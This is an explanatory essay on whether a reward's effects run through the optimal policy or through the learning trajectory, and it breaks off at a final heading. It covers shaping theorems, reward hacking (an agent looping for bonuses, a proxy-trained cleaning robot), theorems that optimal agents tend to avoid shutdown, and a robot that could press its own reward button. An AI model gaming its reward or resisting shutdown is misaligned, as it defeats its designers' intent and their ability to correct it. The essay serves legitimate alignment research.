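# Do a reward's properties matter through the optimal policy or through the learning trajectory?

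## What a reward does in training, and two views of why its form matters

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the *agent*, acts and receives a number, the *reward*, that scores what happened. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in future. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play board games, robots that walk, and language models that work through mathematics problems. Somebody has to write the rule that produces the reward, and exactly the same behaviour can be best under many different rules. Researchers disagree about whether the choice among those rules affects anything beyond the time and cost of training.

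### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts in cell 2 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at the left end and a charging dock in cell 5. The *state* is the cell it occupies. Its *actions* are a step left and a step right (a step into the wall leaves it where it is). The reward is 1 when the robot enters the dock and 0 at every other step. Docking ends the run, or *episode*. Everything the robot cannot change at will is part of its *environment*. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat the machinery that computes the reward as part of the environment, even if it is inside the robot.

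What the robot should maximise is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The *discount* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that walks straight to the dock earns its reward on the third step, so its return is $0.9^2 = 0.81$. A robot that first takes one step left needs five steps and has a return of $0.9^4$, about 0.66.

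A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its action in each state. In modern systems it is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each action. Every policy has an expected return. Starting from cell 2, it is 0.81 for "always go right", about 0.34 for tossing a fair coin at every step, and 0 for "always go left". An *optimal policy* has the highest possible expected return, and here that policy is "always go right".

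The answer depends on the discount. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a similar one-dimensional world with three settings. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, so the correct move is better than the alternative only when the robot is already beside the goal. At 0.9 the shortest path is best. At 1, delay doesn't reduce the return, so the two directions tie. In the corridor, a robot that picks its direction by coin toss is certain to reach the dock eventually, so with $\gamma = 1$ and no time limit it is as optimal as one that walks straight there. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a maze robot that earns 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discount, and that shows no improvement after training for a while. The likely cause is a similar tie, since the robot earns the same return however long it takes to escape.

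### One number, two jobs

A reward does two things in training. First, together with the environment and the discount, it gives every policy an expected return, which ranks the policies. A small change to the reward can reverse this ranking. Byrnes gives an example in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* using AlphaZero, the program that taught itself board games. If you swap its +1 for winning with its −1 for losing, the same training produces a player that is very good at losing.

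The reward is also an input to an update. Suppose the robot's policy has one adjustable number $\theta$ for cell 4, next to the dock, and the robot steps right from there with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ that is one half. A simple *policy-gradient* method, which raises the probability of actions that led to high return, changes $\theta$ after the robot has taken action $a$ in state $s$ and collected return $G$:

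$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gave the action, and the last factor is the direction to move $\theta$ to make that action more likely. When $\theta = 0$, this factor is 0.5 for a step to the right. With $\alpha = 1$ and a reward of 1, a single docking moves $\theta$ to 0.5 and the probability of stepping right to 62%. With a reward of 10, it moves $\theta$ to 5 and the probability to 99%. The two rewards rank all policies identically, but they produce quite different policies after one update.

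That formula uses only the returns that followed actions the robot took, not the ranking. If the robot has never found the dock, $G$ is zero and the update changes nothing.

Others have drawn a similar distinction. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates reward that defines a task from reward that lays "bread crumbs" to help an agent learn it. The paper studies only the defining role and leaves learning dynamics to later work. De Font Reaulx asks what reward corresponds to in people and describes two demands that are in tension. Reward should be simple enough to serve as an innate update signal, and it should also be what the agent is trying to achieve.

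### Two views and a position between them

On the **optimal-policy view**, a property of a reward matters only if it changes which policies are optimal. In Sutton and Barto's classic statement, a reward tells the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In chess, their example, a designer should reward only winning, because an agent rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them and still lose the game. Hints about how to win belong in the agent's starting policy or its starting estimates of how good each position is. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) states the view formally: if the purpose of a reward function is to specify desirable behaviour, two reward functions with the same optimal policies are equivalent. Choosing between them is then an engineering problem. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2025) notes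 that countless reward functions yield the optimal behaviour but differ greatly in how fast an agent learns it, so the designer's job is to choose one that helps the agent learn quickly.

Practitioners mostly ignore the textbook advice. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, looking for one that also made learning quick. They point out that Sutton and Barto break their own rule when they add an exploration bonus to the reward of one of their book's agents. These practices are consistent with the optimal-policy view, which allows a reward to include any amount of hinting as long as the optimal policy stays the same. Designers can guarantee this with potential-based shaping, which adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state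 minus the potential of the current one.

On the **learning-trajectory view**, a reward's properties matter through the sequence of updates they cause, whether or not the optimal policy changes. Each reward strengthens some of the computations the network was running when it acted. Which ones it strengthens depends on when the reward arrives, how large it is, what the agent was responding to and what it had already learned. For example, two robots may both end up at the dock and earn the same expected return in the corridor, even though one network responds to the right-hand direction and the other to a lamp above the dock. On this view, a designer has to get the history of reinforcement right. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the best-known version of the argument, in which reward is a reinforcement schedule and does not encode a goal.

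An intermediate position is that a reward's ranking of *all* policies matters, not only which policy comes first. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. If the task is simply "reach the goal as fast as possible", an agent that walks into the fire and an agent that never leaves the start count as equally non-optimal, although any designer would much prefer the idle one. The corridor shows the same thing if an open stairwell replaces the wall. Suppose one reward gives 1 for docking and 0 for a fall, and another gives 1 for docking and −100 for a fall. Both make "always go right" the best policy. But the reward without a penalty ranks the coin-tosser above a robot that shuffles between cells 2 and 3 for ever, while the reward with the penalty ranks the coin-tosser far below it. The ranking of non-optimal policies is the part that matters for a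 robot that will make mistakes.

According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), only three kinds of change preserve the whole ranking: multiplying the reward by a positive number, potential-based shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. The middle position is a claim about rankings, and the rewards of 1 and 10 in the corridor give the same ranking. Anyone who thinks the difference between those two rewards can have effects that last beyond training therefore holds the learning-trajectory view instead.

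### How rewards can differ

Ten properties come up again and again in this dispute. The last column of the table gives the optimal-policy view's test for each.

| Property | Example | Do the same policies stay optimal? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scale | Docking pays 10 instead of 1 | Yes |
| Constant offset | Every step pays 1 extra | Yes in a task that never ends; often no if episodes end |
| Shaping | Steps towards the dock earn a bonus | Yes if potential-based; otherwise perhaps not |
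| Density | Every cell on the way pays something, not just the dock | Depends on the amounts |
| Delay | The payment for docking comes ten steps late | Yes if every payment is equally late |
| Noise | The dock pays 0 or 2 on a coin toss | Yes, because the average is still 1 |
| Order over training | For the first thousand runs cell 3 pays; after that only the dock does | Yes, for the reward in force at the end |
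| Reasoning before a rewarded answer | One language model calculates a sum, another copies a leaked answer; both earn 1 | Yes; both routes are optimal |
| Prompt | A model earns reward for a shortcut under instructions that forbid it, or under instructions that allow it | Training settles this only for the prompts it includes |
| Behaviour or internal states | A penalty for lying follows a lie that someone caught, or a reading of the network's activations | Often no |

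Adding a constant $c$ to every reward can change the best policy if the task can end. In a task that never ends, it adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the value of every state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But the corridor task ends when the robot reaches the dock. If the robot gets an extra reward of 1 per step, with $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight to the dock is worth 3.52 and wandering forever is worth 10, so the best policy is to avoid the dock.

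A reward's density matters because an agent may never receive a sparse one. If the dock were twenty cells away and the robot had only twenty steps, a robot that chose each move by coin toss would reach it about once in a million runs. The obvious remedy is to reward progress, but this can reinforce the wrong behavior. Murphy describes a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

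The last row needs explaining. In the usual mathematics, a reward depends on states and actions, so it cannot distinguish two agents that behave alike. Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. Nearly all rewards in the literature are behaviorist, though curiosity bonuses are a rare exception. He worries that under such a reward, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for *getting caught* lying. A reward that also depends on the network's internal states could separate the two, at least if the reading of those states is accurate.

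### What the views predict, and when each is right

Suppose two rewards have the same optimal policies, and an engineer trains one agent on each until neither improves. On the optimal-policy view, the agents should end up equally good at the task, and the only differences that matter are training time and reliability. On the middle position, that conclusion can be relied on only if the rewards rank all policies the same way. If they agree only on the best policies, agents that fall short of optimal may do so in different ways. On the learning-trajectory view, the agents may differ even if the rewards rank all policies the same way and the agents behave identically in training. The difference would then appear when conditions change.

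A useful test of the two views has to compare rewards that share an optimal policy. Much everyday evidence that reward design matters doesn't meet this condition. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how designers speed up learning by rewarding means as well as ends, which may leave an agent pursuing the means. When Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to write rewards for a simple grid world, 53% wrote one whose optimal policy departed from the intended task, which is a mistake on either view.

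The optimal-policy view is correct in some settings. Value iteration, for example, is a procedure for small problems whose rules are fully known. It repeatedly updates its estimate of every state's value, and with a discount below 1 the estimates converge to the same values from any starting guess. If there is only one optimal policy, the learning trajectory doesn't affect the final policy. The trajectory does matter when training departs from this setting in any of three ways.

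One such case is a tie, where more than one policy is optimal. With $\gamma = 1$, the straight walker and the coin-tosser are both optimal, so the starting network and the updates it happens to receive determine which one training produces. Such ties arise constantly in language models because many chains of reasoning end in the same correct answer.

Training also tends to stop before the optimum. Sutton and Barto say that agents rarely learn an optimal policy in practice. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions, and they suggest that TD-Gammon, though exceptionally skilled, may have chosen badly in a large fraction of them, because those positions never arise in games between experts. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) criticise the field's habit of treating learning as a search that ends when it finds the solution. That picture makes it natural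 to ask only about the optimum. If an agent stops short of the optimum, the order in which it learned things can matter, but training it for longer can cause a different problem. Byrnes, writing about a hypothetical AI that learns as the brain does, argues that stopping the updates early makes the agent's desires depend on the path it took, while continuing them fits those desires ever more closely to the reward, including the reward's errors.

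New situations are the remaining departure, and probably the one that matters most for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. If the lamp is moved to the left end of the corridor, the robot that reached the dock by direction and the one that reached it by following the lamp will walk opposite ways, though no reward computed in the original corridor distinguished them. A defender of the optimal-policy view can fairly reply that if the robots train in corridors where the lamp's position varies, only the one that really heads for the dock stays optimal. That works for every cue the designer thinks to vary. For other cues, optimality in training doesn't determine which behavior the agent learns, and only experiments can settle whether the timing, density or context of reward does.

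## Theorems on which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged

An agent can pursue a reward meant as a hint instead of the task itself. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they report that they at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on each lap while it faced the goal and losing nothing while it faced away.

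A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their theorem is the main mathematical support for the optimal-policy view.

### Potential-based shaping

The designer picks a *potential* $\Phi$, which is any function that gives each state a number. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward

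$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the original reward $R$. You can think of the potential as height. The agent earns reward for climbing and pays it back on the way down, so it can't profit from going round in a circle.

The proof uses *action values*. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward and everything after it:

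$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the brackets:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward $R + F$, with $Q^* - \Phi$ in place of $Q^*$. When the discount is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the optimal action values under the shaped reward are the original ones minus $\Phi(s)$. Since $\Phi(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

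Klassen points out that the same shift applies to the value of *every* policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Jenner and colleagues explain this by summing the discounted shaping rewards along a run of $T$ steps. The intermediate potentials cancel, leaving $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$ because it doesn't control where it starts, and in a task that never ends, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded.

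A short corridor illustrates this. It has two cells, A and B, followed by a goal that ends the episode. The discount is 0.9, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. A step left from A hits a wall and leaves the agent in A. B has a potential of 0.5, and A and the goal each have a potential of 0. A step from A to B therefore adds $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ to the reward, and a step out of B in either direction subtracts 0.5. The table compares this with a cruder hint, a plain bonus of 0.5 each time the agent enters B.

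| Cell and action | Original reward | Potential of 0.5 at B | Bonus of 0.5 for entering B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, left | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.37 |
| A, right | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.63 |
| B, left | 0.81 | 0.31 | 2.37 |
| B, right | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With the potential, both values at B fall by 0.5, both values at A stay the same, and stepping right is still best in each cell. With the plain bonus, the best action at B changes to going back to A. Starting from A, an agent that finishes collects $0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.4$, while one that goes back and forth forever collects 0.5 on every other step, for a discounted total of $0.5/(1-0.81)$, or about 2.63. The bicycle agent rode in circles for the same reason. In this example, any entry bonus above about 0.21 makes going back and forth better than finishing.

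If a time limit can stop a run in an ordinary state, the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ depends on where the agent is when time runs out, which the agent can influence. Suppose B has a potential of 5 and the corridor run stops after three steps. Going straight to the goal gives a return of 0.9, while moving to B, back to A and into B again gives about 3.65. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard fix, due to Grzes, which is to count the potential as zero in whatever state the episode ends. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to reach the end eventually.

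### When other hints are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer assumes nothing about how actions lead from state to state, potential-based shaping is the only kind of added reward that is certain to leave the best policy unchanged. For any other kind, there is some environment in which the new reward makes a bad policy optimal.

The condition about assumptions matters. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.1 for entering B is not potential-based, but it does no harm because finishing is still worth more than looping. If the door to the goal stuck and opened on only one try in twenty, trying the door from B until it opened would be worth 0.34 and looping for the bonus would be worth 0.47, so the bonus would change the best policy. A designer therefore needs to know how the door behaves to be sure the bonus is safe.

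Jenner and colleagues showed that partial knowledge of the environment may not help much. If the designer knows which moves are impossible but not how likely the others are, potential-based shaping is still the only safe addition, as long as the agent might have separate actions for reaching each possible next state. Moving reward between an action's possible outcomes is safe only if the designer knows their exact probabilities, because the action's average reward has to stay the same.

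The theorem doesn't cover many of the bonuses that engineers use. Exploration bonuses, for example, often depend on what the agent has seen before, so they aren't a function of a single move. Forbes and colleagues recall an agent that was rewarded for reaching places it couldn't predict and got stuck watching a screen of random flashing images. They prove that a potential can depend on the whole history of training without changing the optimal policy, if the designer handles the end of each episode correctly, and they give a method for converting most exploration bonuses into this form. In two small test environments, the converted bonuses kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy, and some also sped up training.

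### Shaping as a different starting point

If shaping leaves the optimum alone, what does it change? Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives an exact answer for agents that store their action values in a table. The standard algorithm, Q-learning, starts with a guess for each entry and corrects it after every step, where $r$ is the reward just received and $\alpha$ is again the learning rate:

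$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but whose initial value estimates are each higher by $\Phi(s)$. Wiewiora proved by induction that if both go through the same experiences, every correction is the same size for both, so their estimates always differ by $\Phi(s)$. This difference is the same for all actions in a state. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between a state's estimates, so under these rules the two learners choose each action with the same probability.

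In the corridor, with a learning rate of 0.5 and a table of zeros, an agent without shaping learns nothing from its first step from A to B, because the reward and the estimated value of B are both zero. The shaped agent receives 0.45 and raises its estimate for that step to 0.225. An agent without shaping whose entries for B start at 0.5 makes the same update. These last two agents therefore favour going right before they have reached the goal.

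In the ideal case, the potential equals the true value of each state, here 0.9 for A and 1 for B. Every correct step then gives a reward of exactly 0, bumping into the wall gives -0.09, and turning back from B gives -0.19, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would act perfectly. This potential greatly changes the learning problem but leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues tested a rough version in a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time. They estimated the number of steps remaining as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of that estimate as the potential.

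So the central theorem of the optimal-policy view describes a reward change that alters the learning trajectory but not the optimal policy. Sutton and Barto advise putting hints in the agent's starting estimates rather than in the reward. Potential-based shaping is consistent with that advice for an agent that stores its estimates in a table, because there the shaping is equivalent to a choice of starting estimates.

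The effect on the trajectory can be large. Wiewiora notes that if the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to first find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values and a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially. A badly chosen potential can therefore make learning impractically slow. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a terrible potential wastes exploration, but "damage is limited because optimal policy remains unchanged". Someone who holds the learning-trajectory view would accept the theorem but dispute that the damage is limited, because the agent may not overcome a bad start if training stops early or the network's early habits persist.

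Forbes and colleagues report that Devlin and Kudenko extended shaping to potentials that change over time. These also preserve the optimal policy, but Wiewiora's equivalence does not cover them, because no choice of starting table reproduces them. A designer can therefore keep changing the potential during training, affecting learning beyond the initial guess, without changing which policy is best.

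### Scale and constant offsets

Multiplying every reward by a positive number does not change the ranking of policies. An exercise in Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions* uses this to scale all values to between 0 and 1.

The reward's scale matters when the agent maximises something besides return. Many algorithms add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a method that models human demonstrators this way, so that it can treat their lapses as random mistakes. The best policy for such an agent, often called the soft-optimal policy, is a compromise between reward and randomness. If the agent makes a single choice between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 0, and the entropy bonus has weight 1, the soft-optimal policy takes the better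 action with probability $e/(1+e)$, about 73%. If the larger reward is 10 instead, the probability is above 99.99%. Making the reward ten times larger has the same effect on behaviour as making the entropy bonus ten times smaller.

This is consistent with the optimal-policy view, because the real objective includes the entropy bonus, and scaling the reward changes the optimum of that objective. Still, a designer who reads in a textbook that scaling is harmless and then trains with an entropy bonus will get a different final policy than the textbook led them to expect. Potential-based shaping remains harmless even with the bonus, because it shifts the values of all actions in a state equally.

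The shaping formula also shows why adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends. If every state has the same potential $k$, shaping adds $\gamma k - k$ to the reward at each step, which is a constant. An offset of $c$ per step is therefore the shaping produced by a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state.

In a task that ends, the final state must have a potential of zero, and adding a constant $c$ to every reward doesn't meet this condition. To keep the best policy unchanged, the designer would have to add $c/(1-\gamma)$ instead of $c$ on the last step, to make up for the later additions the agent loses by finishing. With $c = 1$ and a discount of 0.9, the agent would get an extra 10 on that step, which equals the value of wandering forever in the five-cell corridor.

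A negative offset favours short episodes, and engineers often want that. The grid of Ng and colleagues charges 1 per step so that the shortest path is best. But the agent may have a worse way to end the episode. If a stairwell replaces the wall next to A and a fall pays nothing, a charge of more than 1 per step makes it optimal to jump. (An offset can also alter how an agent learns in tasks where it leaves the optimum alone, which is a separate matter.)

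### Rankings below the top

These results concern the best policy, which an agent may never reach. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) therefore consider the whole ranking of policies. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the agent trains on. The pair is *hackable* if, for some two policies, the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. They make no assumption about how training proceeds or whether it reaches an optimum.

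Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the three rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy pays 1 for each. The best policy under both rewards is to clean everything, so the two are equivalent if only the optimal policy matters. But cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 under the proxy and cleaning only the kitchen scores 1, while their true values are 2.5 and 3. A robot that switched from the kitchen to the other two rooms would raise its proxy score but do worse. If the kitchen were really worth 2, no such reversal would exist among policies that either clean a room or don't.

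That last condition can fail once the robot is allowed to act at random. Suppose cleaning each of the three rooms is worth 1 point on the true reward, and the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom. There is no reversal among the eight possible sets of rooms. Now let the robot clean each room with some probability. Cleaning the attic 60% of the time and nothing else scores 0.6 on both rewards. Cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen always scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order.

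Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards that each distinguish between at least some policies are either hackable or rank all policies identically. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there. If two such rewards rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one return and lowers the other, and an agent with free choice of probabilities can make that change. The result holds even if we consider only policies close to the proxy's optimum, because there is still room for small changes. But for any finite list with at least two genuinely different policies, a harmless proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

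This is a strong result for the middle position, perhaps too strong, because hackability means only that a reversal exists somewhere. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict and that some reversals are harmless. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to pass through a policy that solves climate change and then abandon it for a better dishwashing score. How often harmful reversals occur during training depends on the sequence of policies the agent goes through, which they leave to future work. Potential-based shaping passes even their strict test. They advise treating a learned reward as an aid to producing a policy, and validating that policy before deploying it.

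### What optimal policies would do with power

Some of the best-known formal arguments about dangerous AI concern optimal policies, so their force depends on whether a reward's properties matter through the optimal policy. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask what an optimal policy tends to look like when you know the environment but not the reward. They define a state's power as the return an optimal agent could obtain from there, averaged over possible reward functions and rescaled. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state averages 1/2 per step. An agent that can choose between two permanent states averages 2/3, and one that can choose among three averages 3/4.

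Turner's blog post on the work, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, uses a small game to show how this affects behaviour. The agent can eat candy now, or wait and then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. Whichever of the three it picks, it stays there for ever. If it cares enough about the future, waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because each of the three endings is equally likely to be the best.

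The general proof swaps rewards between states instead of drawing them at random. If the dead end is optimal under some reward function, swapping its reward with that of an ending on the other side makes the other side optimal. So among all the ways to assign the same set of rewards to the states, at least as many favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the dead end. If shutdown is modelled as a state with no exit, then for most reward functions an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown, provided it has other states to settle in. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

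If the optimal-policy view is right, potential-based shaping can't train the tendency away, because it can't change which policies are optimal. The designer would need a reward with a different optimum.

Turner and colleagues note that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite environments. They also note that "most" counts every reassignment of rewards equally, although designers choose rewards on purpose, and that in some environments the best policy for most reward functions does not seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement of optimality. Its theorems instead require the decision-making process to be *retargetable*, meaning that changing a parameter such as the reward can redirect its choices. If more changes redirect the process towards keeping its options open than away from doing so,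 it will keep them open for most settings of the parameter.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the argument to training. They grant that an agent may not learn to pursue its training reward, but assume that it learns some goal from the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function under which its behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level".

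Suppose the agent is now in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training does not constrain the rewards for states the agent never visited, so swapping those rewards always gives another compatible goal. If the agent can reach $n$ new states and revisit each often enough for its reward to count more than once, then for every goal that makes shutdown optimal, $n$ different swaps make carrying on optimal. At least $n/(n+1)$ of the compatible goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown, which is 90% for nine such states.

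The result depends on several assumptions that Krakovna and Kramar state. They assume that the agent learns a goal, that rewards are never negative, that the agent gives high weight to the future, that the new situation leads to no state seen in training, and that training picks a goal from the compatible set at random, with each equally likely. The learning-trajectory view rejects the last assumption most directly. On that view, the history of updates heavily favours some compatible goals over others, and counting the goals doesn't reveal which ones.

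In May 2023, Turner added a note to his earlier blog post, calling its narrow technical claims correct but the post "practically irrelevant to alignment". He said it badly misrepresented what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, and referred readers to his argument that reward is not the optimization target. He thought the sequel on retargetability treated rewards more realistically.

Philosophers have criticised the theorems on other grounds. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading ones face five challenges. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the underlying idea, but argues that theorems offer it only limited support when they make substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment. It also questions how much the idea predicts about real agents, and suggests that it predicts more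 about those with a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Turner's objection is narrower but probably more damaging to the original theorem, because it applies even if every assumption about the environment is true. If training doesn't produce an agent that maximises its reward function, we can't determine what the agent will do just from what would maximise that function.

### If the theorems settle the question

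A designer who trusts these theorems needs to check for bonuses that don't come from a potential, constants added to the reward in any task the agent can end, and the value of the potential in final states. The reward's scale also matters if the algorithm rewards randomness as well. If the agent may stop short of the optimum, the designer also needs to check how the reward ranks mediocre policies. How often the agent gets hints affects only how much training it needs, provided that the hints come from a potential. The designer doesn't need to check the order in which the agent met its rewards or the reasoning that preceded them.

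This list is only as reliable as the assumption that training converges to the optimum, which requires the agent to keep trying every action. Without that, two rewards with the same optimal policy can produce opposite behaviour, even in the two-cell corridor. Take a table learner that starts from zeros, always picks the action with the highest estimate, and breaks ties at random. With a potential of 0.5 at B, it soon goes straight to the goal every time. With a potential of −0.5 at B, its first step right from A earns a reward of −0.45, which makes that action look worse than bumping into the wall, whose estimate is still 0. From then on, it walks into the wall whenever it is in A. It never revises its low estimate for the step right, even if it reached the goal from B on its first run. A small amount of random exploration would fix this, and with only two cells it would take few extra steps.

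The theorems also compare policies within one fixed set of situations. Ng and colleagues' guarantee holds no matter which states the actions lead to, so a planner that used its reward function to work out the best route through a new building would behave the same with or without shaping. But a trained network usually keeps only its policy, and the guarantee doesn't constrain what that policy does in states that training never reached.

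## The argument that reward is reinforcement, and the replies to it

Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that training doesn't generally produce an agent that maximises its reward. He later added that the argument concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which don't plan with a model of the world.

### One title, two claims

The title covers two claims, one about agents' motives and one about what reward is. On motives, Turner argues that trained agents won't come to value the reward signal mainly and for its own sake. He calls an agent that does value reward this way a *reward optimizer*, which he defines as one that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. For example, it would take reward with no pizza over a pizza that triggers no reward. It doesn't need to represent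 reward explicitly.

The other claim is that reward is a reinforcement schedule. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". When a robot gets a reward of 1 for binning a can, the reward triggers an update that strengthens whatever the network was doing to recognise trash, approach it and put it away. Engineers usually read a reward function as a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Turner thinks this is a mistake, because the reward of 1 isn't a measure of how good a binned can is.

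The dispute about reward properties depends on the schedule claim, that the details of the reinforcement schedule shape an agent's values. This claim can be true without the claim that agents don't optimize reward, and vice versa. An agent might become a reward optimizer only because of a particular history of reinforcement. An agent that cares nothing for reward might still end up with the same values under every reward that shares an optimal policy, in which case the details of the schedule wouldn't matter.

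Turner mentions reward shaping in a footnote as the most prominent counterexample to the engineers' reading. A designer who rewards a robot for each step towards the dock doesn't believe that steps are valuable in themselves. The counterexample is weakened by the fact that potential-based rewards cancel out over a run, so a defender of the usual reading can say that the shaped reward encodes the same preferences in a different form. But many engineers add bonuses that don't cancel out, and they clearly mean those as training aids too.

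### The robot and the button

In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press triggers credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier actions or computations to strengthen. While the robot bins trash, its network is mostly processing trash, cans and the position of its own arm, so the press strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot then learns how the button works and could press it itself. Training hasn't given it a motive to do so, because no press has ever followed a computation of the form "do this because it gets the button pressed". A robot that wants trash put away even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and it would put away less trash later.

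A toy version makes the step about credit assignment exact. Suppose a robot facing an object reaches for it with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where

$$z = w_{\text{trash}}\,x_{\text{trash}} + w_{\text{press}}\,x_{\text{press}}$$

Here $x_{\text{trash}}$ is the strength of an internal signal that the object is trash, and $x_{\text{press}}$ is the strength of a signal that reaching for it will get the button pressed. After a reach that earns return $G$, the policy-gradient rule adds $\alpha G(1-p)x$ to each weight, where $x$ is that weight's signal. Suppose two robots earn the same reward for the same action, with both weights starting at 0 and $\alpha$ and $G$ equal to 1. In the first robot, the trash signal has strength 1 and the press signal has strength 0, so the reward moves $w_{\text{trash}}$ to 0.5 and leaves $w_{\text{press}}$ at 0. In the second, both signals have strength 1, so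 both weights move to 0.5. If each robot is then placed in front of the unguarded button with no trash around, the first reaches for it half the time, as it did before training, and the second reaches for it 62% of the time.

Real networks also build new internal signals as they train, so a signal that is absent at the start can appear later. In the first version of his essay, Turner described reward in policy-gradient methods as reinforcing computations that already existed. He corrected this in November 2022, but he still thinks updates more easily build on computations the network already has. For example, a learner that already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general.

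### Convergence and selection

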